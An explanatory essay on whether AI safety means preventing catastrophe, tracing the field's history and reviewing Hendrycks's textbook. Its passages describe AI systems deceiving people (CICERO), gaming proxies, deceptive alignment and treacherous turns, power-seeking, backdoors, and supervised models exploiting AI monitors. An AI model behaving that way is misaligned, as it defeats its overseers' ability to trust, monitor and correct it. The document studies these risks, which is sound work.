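# Books and research by machine learning practitioners on AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe

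## What does it mean to define AI safety by catastrophe?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some include everything from a hiring program that marks down women's applications to a machine that nobody can switch off. Others use the term wholly or mainly for work on catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or the lasting loss of human control over society. Critics of this narrower usage often describe catastrophe as a concern of philosophers. They say the case for focusing on it rests on thought experiments, and that the people who build AI systems have done little serious technical work on it.

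That objection is at least partly factual, since anyone can look up who produced the books, theorems and experiments on catastrophic risk and what training they had. But the answer depends on what counts as AI safety, as a catastrophe and as technical work, so we need to define those terms first.

### The basic terms

Nearly all of today's AI comes from machine learning. Engineers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, supply examples or a score to aim at, and have a computer change the numbers a little at a time to improve the results. They do not write out the rules for the task. The makers of a chatbot, for example, first train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then adjust it using people's judgments of which answers are better. This works even if nobody understands what the final numbers mean. Safety is hard in large part because developers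 cannot just read the program to find out what it will do.

Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which could be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under either definition, an aligned system can still be dangerous, because whoever it serves may want something terrible.

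Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, which normally means that alignment has failed. Both terms also appear in government discussions of AI risk. Fearnley and Habli (2025) note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

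Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is its most extreme form, the chance of human extinction or of drastic and permanent damage to humanity's prospects. If somebody used an AI system to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Rule by machines that people could never remove from power might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

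### Three definitions of the field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), philosophers at Stanford and Rutgers University–Newark, distinguish three ways to define the field's scope. They defend the broadest, partly because they think it unifies the field better and partly because they expect it to prevent more harm.

The broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes both a test of whether a language model will give instructions for making a chemical weapon and *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared how accurately commercial programs classify the gender of different groups of people.

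This definition is broad, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it doesn't cover everything, because plenty of ethical work on AI has some aim other than reducing harm. One of their examples is algorithmic recourse, which gives people who have lost out in an automated decision an explanation of what would have changed the outcome, and perhaps a way to challenge it. Its purpose is to help the person understand the decision, and it need not prevent any later harm. Research on how technology might support new forms of political representation falls outside the definition for a similar reason.

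The Catastrophic Conception defines AI safety as exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems. It clearly includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one such method, debate, an AI system defends its answer against another system, often a copy of itself, while a person watches. A person who can't judge the original answer may still be able to judge who won the argument, and can use that verdict to train the system. The definition excludes *Gender Shades* or gives it at most a marginal place.

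The phrase "exclusively or primarily" blurs the important difference between "no place" and "a marginal one". A researcher can think that catastrophe deserves most of the field's attention and still count bias research as safety research. The definition also ties the size of the harm to the date of the system, but research on existing systems can also address catastrophic harm. For example, researchers run dangerous-capability evaluations on existing models to test whether they can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

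Under the last definition, the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that studies how engineered systems fail. Work belongs to the field to the extent that it uses that discipline's methods: identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. Anomaly detection fits easily, since it means building software that detects when an AI system receives an input outside its intended range. A proposal to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them does not fit, even if it would prevent a great deal of harm, because it is policy and uses no engineering method.

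This engineering definition includes only some of the work on catastrophe. It excludes the theoretical argument that machines with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources, but includes experimental work on two well-known faults in trained systems. Reward misspecification means training a system on a measure of success that differs from what the designers want. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat research on both as hazard identification, which is ordinary engineering practice, but writers who argue that AI could be catastrophic cite the same faults as evidence.

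Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition if shown it. As evidence that the narrower one is also in use, they point to how people describe the field. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community in 2024, described its members as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. In the same year David Dalrymple and colleagues, several of them prominent AI researchers, described the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI used milder words in 2021. They defined safety research in machine learning as work that makes the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where the long tail means rare but extreme events.

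Machine learning researchers wrote two of these formulations, and the people objecting to them are philosophers, which casts some doubt on the idea that philosophers imposed the catastrophic definition on everyone else. But the phrase "survival of the human species" in a researcher's introduction doesn't prove that the technical work behind it has much to do with survival.

### An explicit narrow definition

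The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on large-scale risks from technology, gives a detailed, narrow definition in its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. It covers analysis of the most probable ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could make that less likely. It also covers technical research that could, if it succeeded, help to bring the existential risk from highly impactful AI down "to extremely low levels". The document defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", and gives extinction as the example.

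The technical examples are fairly ordinary computer science that counts as safety work under certain conditions. Interpretability, the study of how a trained model turns inputs into outputs, counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether the system could cause such a catastrophe in circumstances unlike its training. Work on objectives counts when it removes a system's incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources. The list also includes protecting advanced AI from cyberattack and building benchmarks for problems that earlier analysis has identified. The institute even counts arguments that an existing list of technical problems is misguided.

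The institute counts some projects as AI existential safety research only if they are part of a coherent plan for generalising and applying them to minimise existential risk. These include work to keep autonomous vehicles from colliding, to keep programs that predict reoffending from discriminating by race, and to improve the general competence of AI systems. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment, but only the one with such a plan would be doing AI existential safety research.

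The institute classes car crashes and biased predictions as "non-existential catastrophes", a much looser use of the word than most people would make. The category also includes disasters that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would certainly call catastrophic. Research on preventing an AI-assisted epidemic that killed millions but left the rest of humanity to recover would need the same coherent plan to count. The institute's definition is therefore narrower than the catastrophe-focused one, but the document is about "AI existential safety" and doesn't claim to define AI safety as a whole. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not accept this defense, because they argue against any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

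### Where the concern came from

This worry predates the field. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described how a machine good enough at design could design a better machine. He thought the resulting "explosion" might lead either to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and wrote that what mattered was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

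Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). Its best-known example is a machine that learns to play war games by fixed rules for scoring a victory. If the rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including national survival. This problem is now called reward misspecification, a term that came into use several decades later. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on how strongly the old passages overlap with discussions on that online forum, which has a long-standing interest in AI risk.

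Later writers most often quote the version of Good's argument in Good (1966), which many of them date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations sometimes omit.

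These three men were not philosophers by trade, but they offered little that a colleague could check. Turing admitted in an earlier paper that he had no very convincing arguments for his views about thinking machines. Burden and colleagues describe almost everything before 2000 as extremely speculative, and they think the astronomer Martin Rees was reasonable to place later people who predicted runaway machine progress at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

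In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted both to build advanced AI and to make it safe. He used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to ask how a machine far more capable than people might remain "Friendly", meaning broadly benevolent and beneficial to humanity. The institute later stopped trying to speed up AI development and concentrated on the danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. This mission focuses on catastrophe but does not use the words "AI safety".

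Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He argued that a system's intelligence does not limit what its goals might be, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily have kinder ones. Steve Omohundro had suggested that systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom developed this idea into instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems are likely to converge on certain behaviours because these are useful for many different goals. One such behaviour is power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources and options because they are useful in this way. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a wide audience. Someone who learned of the subject around then could reasonably have concluded that its leading figures were a philosopher and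 an autodidact.

There was at least one early exception. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, submitted his doctoral dissertation to the University of Lugano in June 2008. Most of Legg (2008), *Machine Super Intelligence*, is technical. It studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in unknown surroundings. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, which no real computer could run because it assumes unlimited computation. Legg identified classes of environment in which such agents can learn to behave optimally. He defined a measure of machine intelligence based on performance across a vast range of environments, giving the most weight to simple ones. He also proved limits on what any computable predictor can achieve and tested a new learning rule for estimating future reward against the standard one.

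The danger comes up in the last chapter, in a section of about three pages titled "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" Legg had just described several routes to machine intelligence, including brain simulation and artificial evolution, and he claimed only that it was not obvious they would all fail. If one succeeded, somebody would soon build a larger and more powerful machine, and Good's intelligence explosion might follow. Humans dominate the earth through intelligence, so the consequences of being surpassed were hard to imagine. Ethical debate has usually lagged behind technology, often far behind. Legg therefore argued that even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future was reason to prepare early, because by the time they looked likely it would be too late to think the issues through.

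This is a prudential argument. It gives no probability and does not explain how a machine would come to do harm. But it shows a trained researcher taking the worry seriously, in work that a committee of computer scientists examined, at a time when, Legg complained, academics in general avoided the subject of truly intelligent machines. Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation devoted to the safe development of powerful AI, and in the next paragraph observed that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The complaint about missing technical work had considerable merit in 2008, and Legg reported the gap even though he was sympathetic.

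### How the name changed

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger writes that the community that worries about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable. Krueger is a machine learning researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, and he considers himself a long-standing member of that community. The term was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of this broadening.

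It worked, up to a point, but its success led people with no particular interest in extinction to call themselves AI safety researchers. Krueger gives the example of Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, who used the title but would not have called himself an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger says that people promoted "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety". Others had moved to "alignment", which around 2015 meant the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone. In his 2021 thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was the more specific term for the existential concern.

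Since then, "safety" and "alignment" have partly swapped meanings. A researcher recently told Krueger that he only did alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff", but five years earlier he might have said the reverse. "AI safety" is again shorthand for worry about existential risk, though it also covers a wider range of concerns. Political attacks on the phrase have led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

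Krueger's account is one participant's recollection, and he presents the 2015 motive as his own view. "Concrete Problems", by Dario Amodei and his co-authors, is consistent with that view because it describes unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed "real-world AI systems", but we can't tell from the wording why they chose it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was already speaking of "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011, so 2015 is better understood as the time the shorter name caught on.

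Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, take nearly the opposite view from Krueger, and regard existential risk as a late addition to the meaning of "safety" in AI rather than its original core. They start from safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have built this idea into international standards for electronics and cars. In AI, they argue, "safety" has undergone concept creep, a psychologist's term for the gradual broadening of words about harm. The word has come to cover other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

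The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Krueger describes a label that one group adopted, while Fearnley and Habli describe an idea with a long history outside AI. They chose their baseline because it is clear and widely used in industry, and did not trace who first used the term "AI safety" or what it meant to them. They also decline to say whether the stretching has been good or bad. Neither history can settle what the name should cover now, because a community may adopt a word for one purpose and find good reasons to keep it for another.

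### Who counts as a practitioner, and what counts as substantial work

Checking the objection against the record takes two tests, the first of which is whether an author is a machine learning practitioner. Authors count if they have done research or engineering in the field, as shown by technical papers, doctoral work or systems they built. Being famous or holding a post at a famous AI company is not enough. Someone who did such research and later moved into policy or campaigning still counts.

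The second test is whether a book or paper is substantial, meaning that it offers a method, a proof, an experiment or a systematic treatment that other people can check. It doesn't have to be peer reviewed, because machine learning researchers publish much of their work, including "Concrete Problems", as preprints, which are papers made public before or without review by independent experts. Whether a result has been reviewed still affects how much readers can rely on it.

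A work can pass the first test because its author is a practitioner, yet fail the second because it contains no technical work on catastrophe. Legg is a practitioner and his dissertation is substantial, but its three pages on danger contain no method, proof or experiment. They are evidence of what a researcher believed in 2008, and listing the thesis as a technical work on catastrophe would exaggerate how much such work exists. Similarly, Krueger's essay on terminology is valuable as testimony but proves nothing technical.

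The reverse also happens, which makes self-taught theorists hard to classify. Yudkowsky has no conventional research record in machine learning, so he does not count as a practitioner, however much practitioners have read him. But a theorem can be checked regardless of who wrote it, so his proofs and the other mathematics from his institute should be judged on whether they are correct. This work can be used to rebut the charge that AI safety has no serious technical work, but it is much less useful against the charge that the people who build AI systems have stayed away.

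Philosophers at AI laboratories raise the opposite problem, because their employer makes them look like practitioners. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, published a conceptual paper on alignment in 2020 that Harding and Kirk-Giannini list among the works an engineering definition would exclude. The paper may be excellent philosophy, but Gabriel's job at an AI laboratory does not make it machine learning research. If a philosopher at a laboratory helps to design and run experiments on models, that work should count as a research record, as it would for anyone else.

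Turing, Wiener and Good fit the first test badly because the field barely existed when they wrote, so they had little chance to build a record in it. It is best not to count them on either side.

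## What does the textbook by Dan Hendrycks contain?

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning practitioner who received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel introduced GELU, an activation function, which is a fixed curve that a unit in a neural network applies to the sum of its inputs before passing the result on. The designers of GPT and several other well-known models adopted GELU. In 2020 Hendrycks led the paper that introduced MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that became one of the standard ways to compare language models.

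Hendrycks is also an advocate, so readers should expect his book to make a case as well as teach a subject. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and campaigns on AI risk, and that organised a well-known public statement about extinction in 2023. He has advised two AI companies, xAI and Scale AI, for a salary of one dollar. He has named *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among the influences that led him to work on safety, but that doesn't make his own work philosophy.

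*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) is the clearest example of a textbook on catastrophic AI risk by a machine learning researcher. CRC Press publishes it in print and as a free download. The book opens with large-scale risks and the basics of AI, then covers how to make AI systems safe, and ends with ethics, economics and governance.

### Definition or choice of subject?

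Hendrycks concentrates on new risks from advanced AI systems, which he describes as "serious, large-scale, and sometimes irreversible threats" that societies are not yet ready for. He writes in the introduction that he does not mean the book to be the definitive guide to all AI risks, and he sets aside many present harms, such as misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, as "already well-addressed by others".

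Hendrycks focuses on catastrophe because one book can't cover everything, other people have covered present harms, and AI is developing quickly. He isn't claiming that present harms fall outside AI safety, and the book does discuss some of them. It has a section of about ten pages on fairness, and one of its main examples of a badly chosen target is an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for health. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

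Hendrycks comes closer to a definition at the start of the fourth chapter, where he suggests treating the field as "a special case of safety engineering" that deals with preventing catastrophes from AI. This combines the engineering and catastrophic conceptions, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat as rivals. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the book's fairness section and much of its material on law and economics, even though the book has "AI Safety" in its title. It works better as an introduction to a chapter on engineering than as a definition of the field.

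### Four sources of catastrophe

The opening chapter is based on "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. It sorts the risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race comes from the competitive environment, organisational risks are accidental, and the risk of rogue AIs comes from inside the systems.

Hendrycks's discussion of malicious use gives most attention to biological and chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that may be deadlier. Someone would still have to make and deliver one of these substances to use it as a weapon.

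Hendrycks also cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. He argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so AI assistants that multiplied it many times would increase the risk by the same factor. This holds only if the newcomers are as likely to want a pandemic as trained scientists, and if know-how is the main obstacle. A would-be attacker may still lack equipment, materials or laboratory practice. But trained scientists may be unusually unlikely to want a pandemic, in which case Hendrycks would be underestimating the increase in risk.

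Hendrycks warns that restricting who can use the most capable systems, though the obvious remedy, can itself cause a catastrophe. A government with exclusive control of powerful AI could watch and suppress a population without millions of willing officials, and such a regime might outlast any dictator.

The section on the AI race covers both armies and companies. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Hendrycks fears that an automated system in Petrov's place might have retaliated. He compares this risk to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars vanished in minutes. The market recovered quickly, but the damage from a "flash war" might be permanent. In its summary of the 2023 paper, the Center for AI Safety adds an argument from evolution.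 A system that obeys the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one that only avoids being caught breaking it, so competition could favour the second kind. The strength of this effect depends on who selects the systems, since customers and regulators can also get rid of those that break the law.

The main example of organisational risk is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after launch in 1986 even though its builders had great expertise and no wish to harm anyone. In a smaller example from AI, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally modified a language model so that it produced "maximally bad output". The center's proposals for these risks are mostly managerial, and include a chief risk officer, an internal audit team, staged releases and having a large share of research staff, such as 30%, work on safety.

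The last category, rogue AIs, covers systems that pursue flawed objectives, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive people. One piece of evidence is CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta trained it to be honest, but it made false promises and betrayed its allies.

This last category is only part of the subject, though critics sometimes treat it as the whole. Terrorism and war could be catastrophic even if every AI system did exactly what its operators told it to do. The chapter mostly relies on historical disasters, small incidents and short invented stories about how something similar might grow. Hendrycks acknowledges that some scenarios are likelier than others and that some rule each other out. The chapter helps identify what could go wrong, but it can't establish how likely any of it is.

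### Single-agent safety

The most technical chapter is about making a single AI system safe. Its main sections cover monitoring, robustness and alignment. Each starts with faults that researchers have seen in real systems, then describes what Hendrycks calls a "tail risk", meaning the extreme outcome those faults might lead to.

Monitoring is hard because nobody can easily interpret the numbers inside a neural network. Hendrycks describes methods that have failed, such as saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a model's decision. Many of these maps look much the same when researchers generate them from a random, untrained model. He is more hopeful about representation reading. Researchers give a model contrasting instructions, such as to speak as an honest person and as a dishonest one, and look for differences in its internal activity that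 might reveal when it is being deceptive.

Models also acquire abilities that nobody intended. In one experiment, simulated players learned hide-and-seek by trial and error. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. When the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers discovered they could "surf" across the arena on a box because of a quirk in the simulated physics.

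The tail risk for monitoring is that a system might acquire new goals as well as new abilities. Training can produce what researchers call a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Good results in training show only that the model's objective worked well in training, as many different objectives might have.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under pressure. Hendrycks begins with proxies, the measurable targets that stand in for what people want. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and people began to breed rats. OpenAI researchers got a similar result when they trained a system to maximise points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle one spot, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race. Hendrycks calls the behaviour that results from this kind of reward misspecification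 "proxy gaming".

He also works through an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. A simple classifier multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds up the results. The original total is −3, which gives a 5% probability that the input belongs to class A. An attacker may change each number by at most 0.5, but ten such changes can together raise the total by 5, to 2, which increases the probability to 88%. (One of the altered numbers in the printed table is wrong, but the calculation uses the correct value.) Real models have vastly more inputs, so an attacker can combine far more small changes.

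The tail risk for robustness concerns AI systems that supervise other AI systems. People may be too slow to check everything, so developers may use one model to train or monitor another. The supervising model is a proxy too, and the supervised one may learn to exploit its mistakes. Hendrycks says nobody knows whether attack or defense will have the advantage, though attackers have had it so far with adversarial examples.

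Hendrycks narrows alignment to control and leaves the choice of values to a later chapter. Some of the deception he describes is mundane, such as a language model repeating a common misconception from its training data. He also warns that a system able to recognise an evaluation might game it, as Volkswagen did with cars that switched to a cleaner setting during emissions tests. The tail risk is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because good evaluations help it reach a hidden goal. It might abruptly change its behaviour once people relax their supervision, which Hendrycks, following Bostrom, calls a treacherous turn. Behavioural tests alone would not be enough against a sufficiently capable system of this kind, so he puts his hopes in examining its internal workings.

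Hendrycks treats power-seeking, the other tail risk in this section, more carefully than the usual argument does. He points out that if power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is close to a tautology that power is useful for achieving goals. He focuses on whether seeking power is rational, and often it isn't. A robot that has to fetch milk quickly would be foolish to seek political office first. Other agents may punish anyone who grabs too much power, and a system's values may rule out the necessary means. A system might even give up power by shutting itself down to protect a database from an intruder.

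Hendrycks then borrows from structural realism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power because no higher authority protects them. AI systems might face similar pressure if they aimed to preserve themselves, had no authority to turn to, could be harmed, planned rationally for the long term and could not be sure of each other's intentions. He says these conditions may not always hold. They also suggest ways to prevent the problem, such as giving AI systems methods to verify one another's intentions.

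The chapter first covers faults that researchers have observed, including proxy gaming, adversarial examples and hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. It then turns to tail risks, including the treacherous turn, for which Hendrycks offers only an argument. The observed faults make that argument more plausible, but they don't show that such faults will grow into a catastrophe.

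He also argues that work that reduces one hazard may not improve safety overall, because it can make models more capable. Training language models on human judgments began partly as a safety method, but it also made the models more capable and so may have hastened new dangers. Language models' scores in subjects as different as philosophy, mathematics and biology correlate at above 0.8, which makes it hard to improve one important ability without improving the rest. But years of making image classifiers more robust to attack brought no matching gain in their general accuracy. Hendrycks concludes that safety researchers should measure how their methods affect both safety and general ability.

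### The disaster risk equation

In the chapter on safety engineering, Hendrycks starts from the classic formula in which risk is the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. He then adds two factors that have more to do with the people at risk:

Risk = the sum, over all hazards, of probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

Hendrycks uses a slippery floor as an example. Probability is the chance that somebody walking on it will fall. Severity depends on the floor, so marble is worse than carpet. Exposure depends on how many people cross the floor and how long it stays wet. Vulnerability is how easily those people get hurt, and is higher for someone with fragile bones.

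An invented example shows how the factors might work for AI. Suppose a system sets the chemical doses at a waterworks and makes 1,000 decisions a year, which is the exposure. Each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerously wrong. A wrong dose would make 500 people ill if they all drank the water, but because of alarms and public warnings, only a fifth fall ill. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 500 × 0.2, or 10 illnesses a year. Halving any one factor would reduce this to 5. An operator who couldn't make the system more accurate could still give it fewer decisions or install better alarms.

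Hendrycks says the equation is not meant to be mathematically rigorous, and one good reason to believe him is that the factors can affect each other. If the system in the invented example became ten times more accurate and the waterworks then gave it twenty times as many decisions, the expected harm would double. Hendrycks also connects the factors to research areas, saying that robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and control reduces probability and severity. But "vulnerability" here means an AI system's weakness to attack, while in the floor example it meant the frailty of the person who falls.

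A common extension of the risk equation divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the divisor is close to zero, and Hendrycks writes that the risk comes out as astronomically large or infinite. This distinguishes ruin from ordinary loss, but it defeats the equation's main purpose. If an asteroid strike and a rogue AI both present infinite risk, nobody can use the equation to decide how to divide a budget between them.

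Elsewhere in the same chapter, Hendrycks says he dislikes talk of "solving the alignment problem" because it implies that risk can fall to zero. He would rather make catastrophic risks negligible, for example by reducing the chance of existential catastrophe to less than 0.01% per century.

### Nines of reliability

A system's reliability is the probability that it will get a given decision right. Engineers often count the nines in this figure, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If *p* is the reliability as a decimal, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*). Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth and makes the average wait for a failure ten times longer. Hendrycks writes that if a single failure would destroy civilisation, one more nine would multiply civilisation's expected lifespan by ten.

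The right-hand column below shows how much this matters over repeated use. It comes from multiplying the reliability by itself 1,000 times.

| Reliability | Nines | Average wait for a failure | Chance of no failure in 1,000 independent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 100 uses | about 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 uses | about 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 uses | about 90% |

A system that is right 99.9% of the time, or has "three nines" of reliability, will probably fail at least once in 1,000 uses. The number of nines measures how likely failure is, but not how severe. As Hendrycks notes, a game-playing program poses far less risk than a self-driving car with the same number of nines.

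The right-hand column also assumes that the uses are independent, so that a failure in one does not change the chance of failure in the others. This is less reasonable for AI systems than for rolls of a die. Copies of a model share the same internal numbers, and so the same blind spots. Hendrycks reports that some attacks on language models also worked on models not used to develop them. Models built from a poisoned original may inherit its backdoor. A backdoored model can also pass almost any number of ordinary tests and then fail every time an attacker uses the trigger, so those tests are very weak evidence of its reliability under attack.

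Dependence can make failures rarer but much worse. If 1,000 copies of a model each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, about one fails per day and people can learn to deal with it. If they share a single flaw that affects all of them or none, there is a 99.9% chance that none fails that day and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the copies with the shared flaw would look perfect for a long time, and the people relying on them would have had no practice dealing with failures when they all failed together.

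Hendrycks gives so much attention to tail events, which have low probability and high impact, partly because they can dominate the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 1,000 ordinary accidents a year at $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year, ten times that of all the ordinary accidents. There is a 99% chance that a decade would pass without such a disaster, and an estimate based only on that decade's accidents would miss most of the expected loss.

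This is a strong argument against ignoring catastrophe just because it hasn't happened yet. But it depends heavily on the probability of the disaster, which can't be estimated from the accident record. If the chance were one in a million, the disaster's expected cost would be $100,000 a year, or 1% of the cost of the ordinary accidents. The arithmetic can show why an unlikely disaster might deserve most of the attention, but someone still has to justify the probability.

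### How technical is it, and who uses it?

Hendrycks says readers of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* do not need to have studied AI or philosophy and can follow the main points without the book's few formulas. Going by the chapter lengths on the publisher's page, the two chapters mainly about machine learning (the introduction to AI and single-agent safety) take up 125 of 488 pages. Those on ethics, collective action and governance take up 212. The book's website adds appendices on reinforcement learning, utility functions and long-tailed distributions for readers who want more.

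The book is only partly technical, and it mostly explains other people's results. It is still substantial work, because it treats the subject systematically and cites sources that a reader can check. Some of the methods it recommends come from research that Hendrycks took part in, including the removal of hazardous knowledge from models, which he and his colleagues tested using a benchmark called WMDP. Anyone who wants to judge the technical case will have to read that research itself.

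The front of the book carries praise from three computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, calls it an important resource, and David Krueger calls it a must-read. Boaz Barak of Harvard calls it "the most comprehensive exposition for the case that AI raises catastrophic risks", and adds that it is worth reading even for people who disagree with some of its arguments. The publisher chose to print these endorsements, so they are not independent reviews, but they do show that respected researchers take the book seriously.

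Outside opinions are easier to find on an earlier course that Hendrycks created. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer in the oil and gas industry found the course's use of safety engineering especially valuable. The reviewer's work with industrial hazards makes this reaction useful, but the reviewer had no work experience in machine learning and thanked Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author on the 2023 paper, for feedback.

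The textbook has been used for teaching. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes a free online course running from July to October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by a four-week project. The course took about five hours a week and was open to people without technical training. In a June 2025 mailing-list message, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, Connor Smith wrote that the book had already helped to teach over 500 students through "our virtual course". That figure comes from the course's organizers and doesn't show how many university departments, if any, have adopted the book.

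## Which other books treat AI as a catastrophic danger, and who wrote them?

Several other books present AI as a possible catastrophe or discuss the possibility at some length. The table below lists nine of them, including one online textbook, in order of publication.

| Title | Year | Author | Training and research record | Place of catastrophe | Technical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher; no research record in machine learning | The whole subject | Low to medium; mostly conceptual argument |
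| *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Max Tegmark | Physicist who also publishes on machine learning | One of several possible futures | Low |
| *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Stuart Russell | Computer scientist; long research record in AI, including machine learning | Central | Low to medium; explains formal work mainly in words |
| *The Precipice* | 2020 | Toby Ord | Philosopher; no research record in machine learning | AI is one of several existential risks | Low on AI |
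| *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | Brian Christian | Science writer with a degree in computer science and philosophy | A smaller theme in a book mostly about existing systems | Medium; explains research without much mathematics |
| *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | 2024 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist; doctorate on detecting intruders from their behaviour | Central | Medium; surveys and theoretical arguments |
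| *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* | 2024 | Marcus Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt | A researcher in the mathematical theory of AI and two of his doctoral students | Discussed at the end | High |
| *AI Safety Atlas* | 2024 | Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet | Software development, teaching and policy | Central | Medium |
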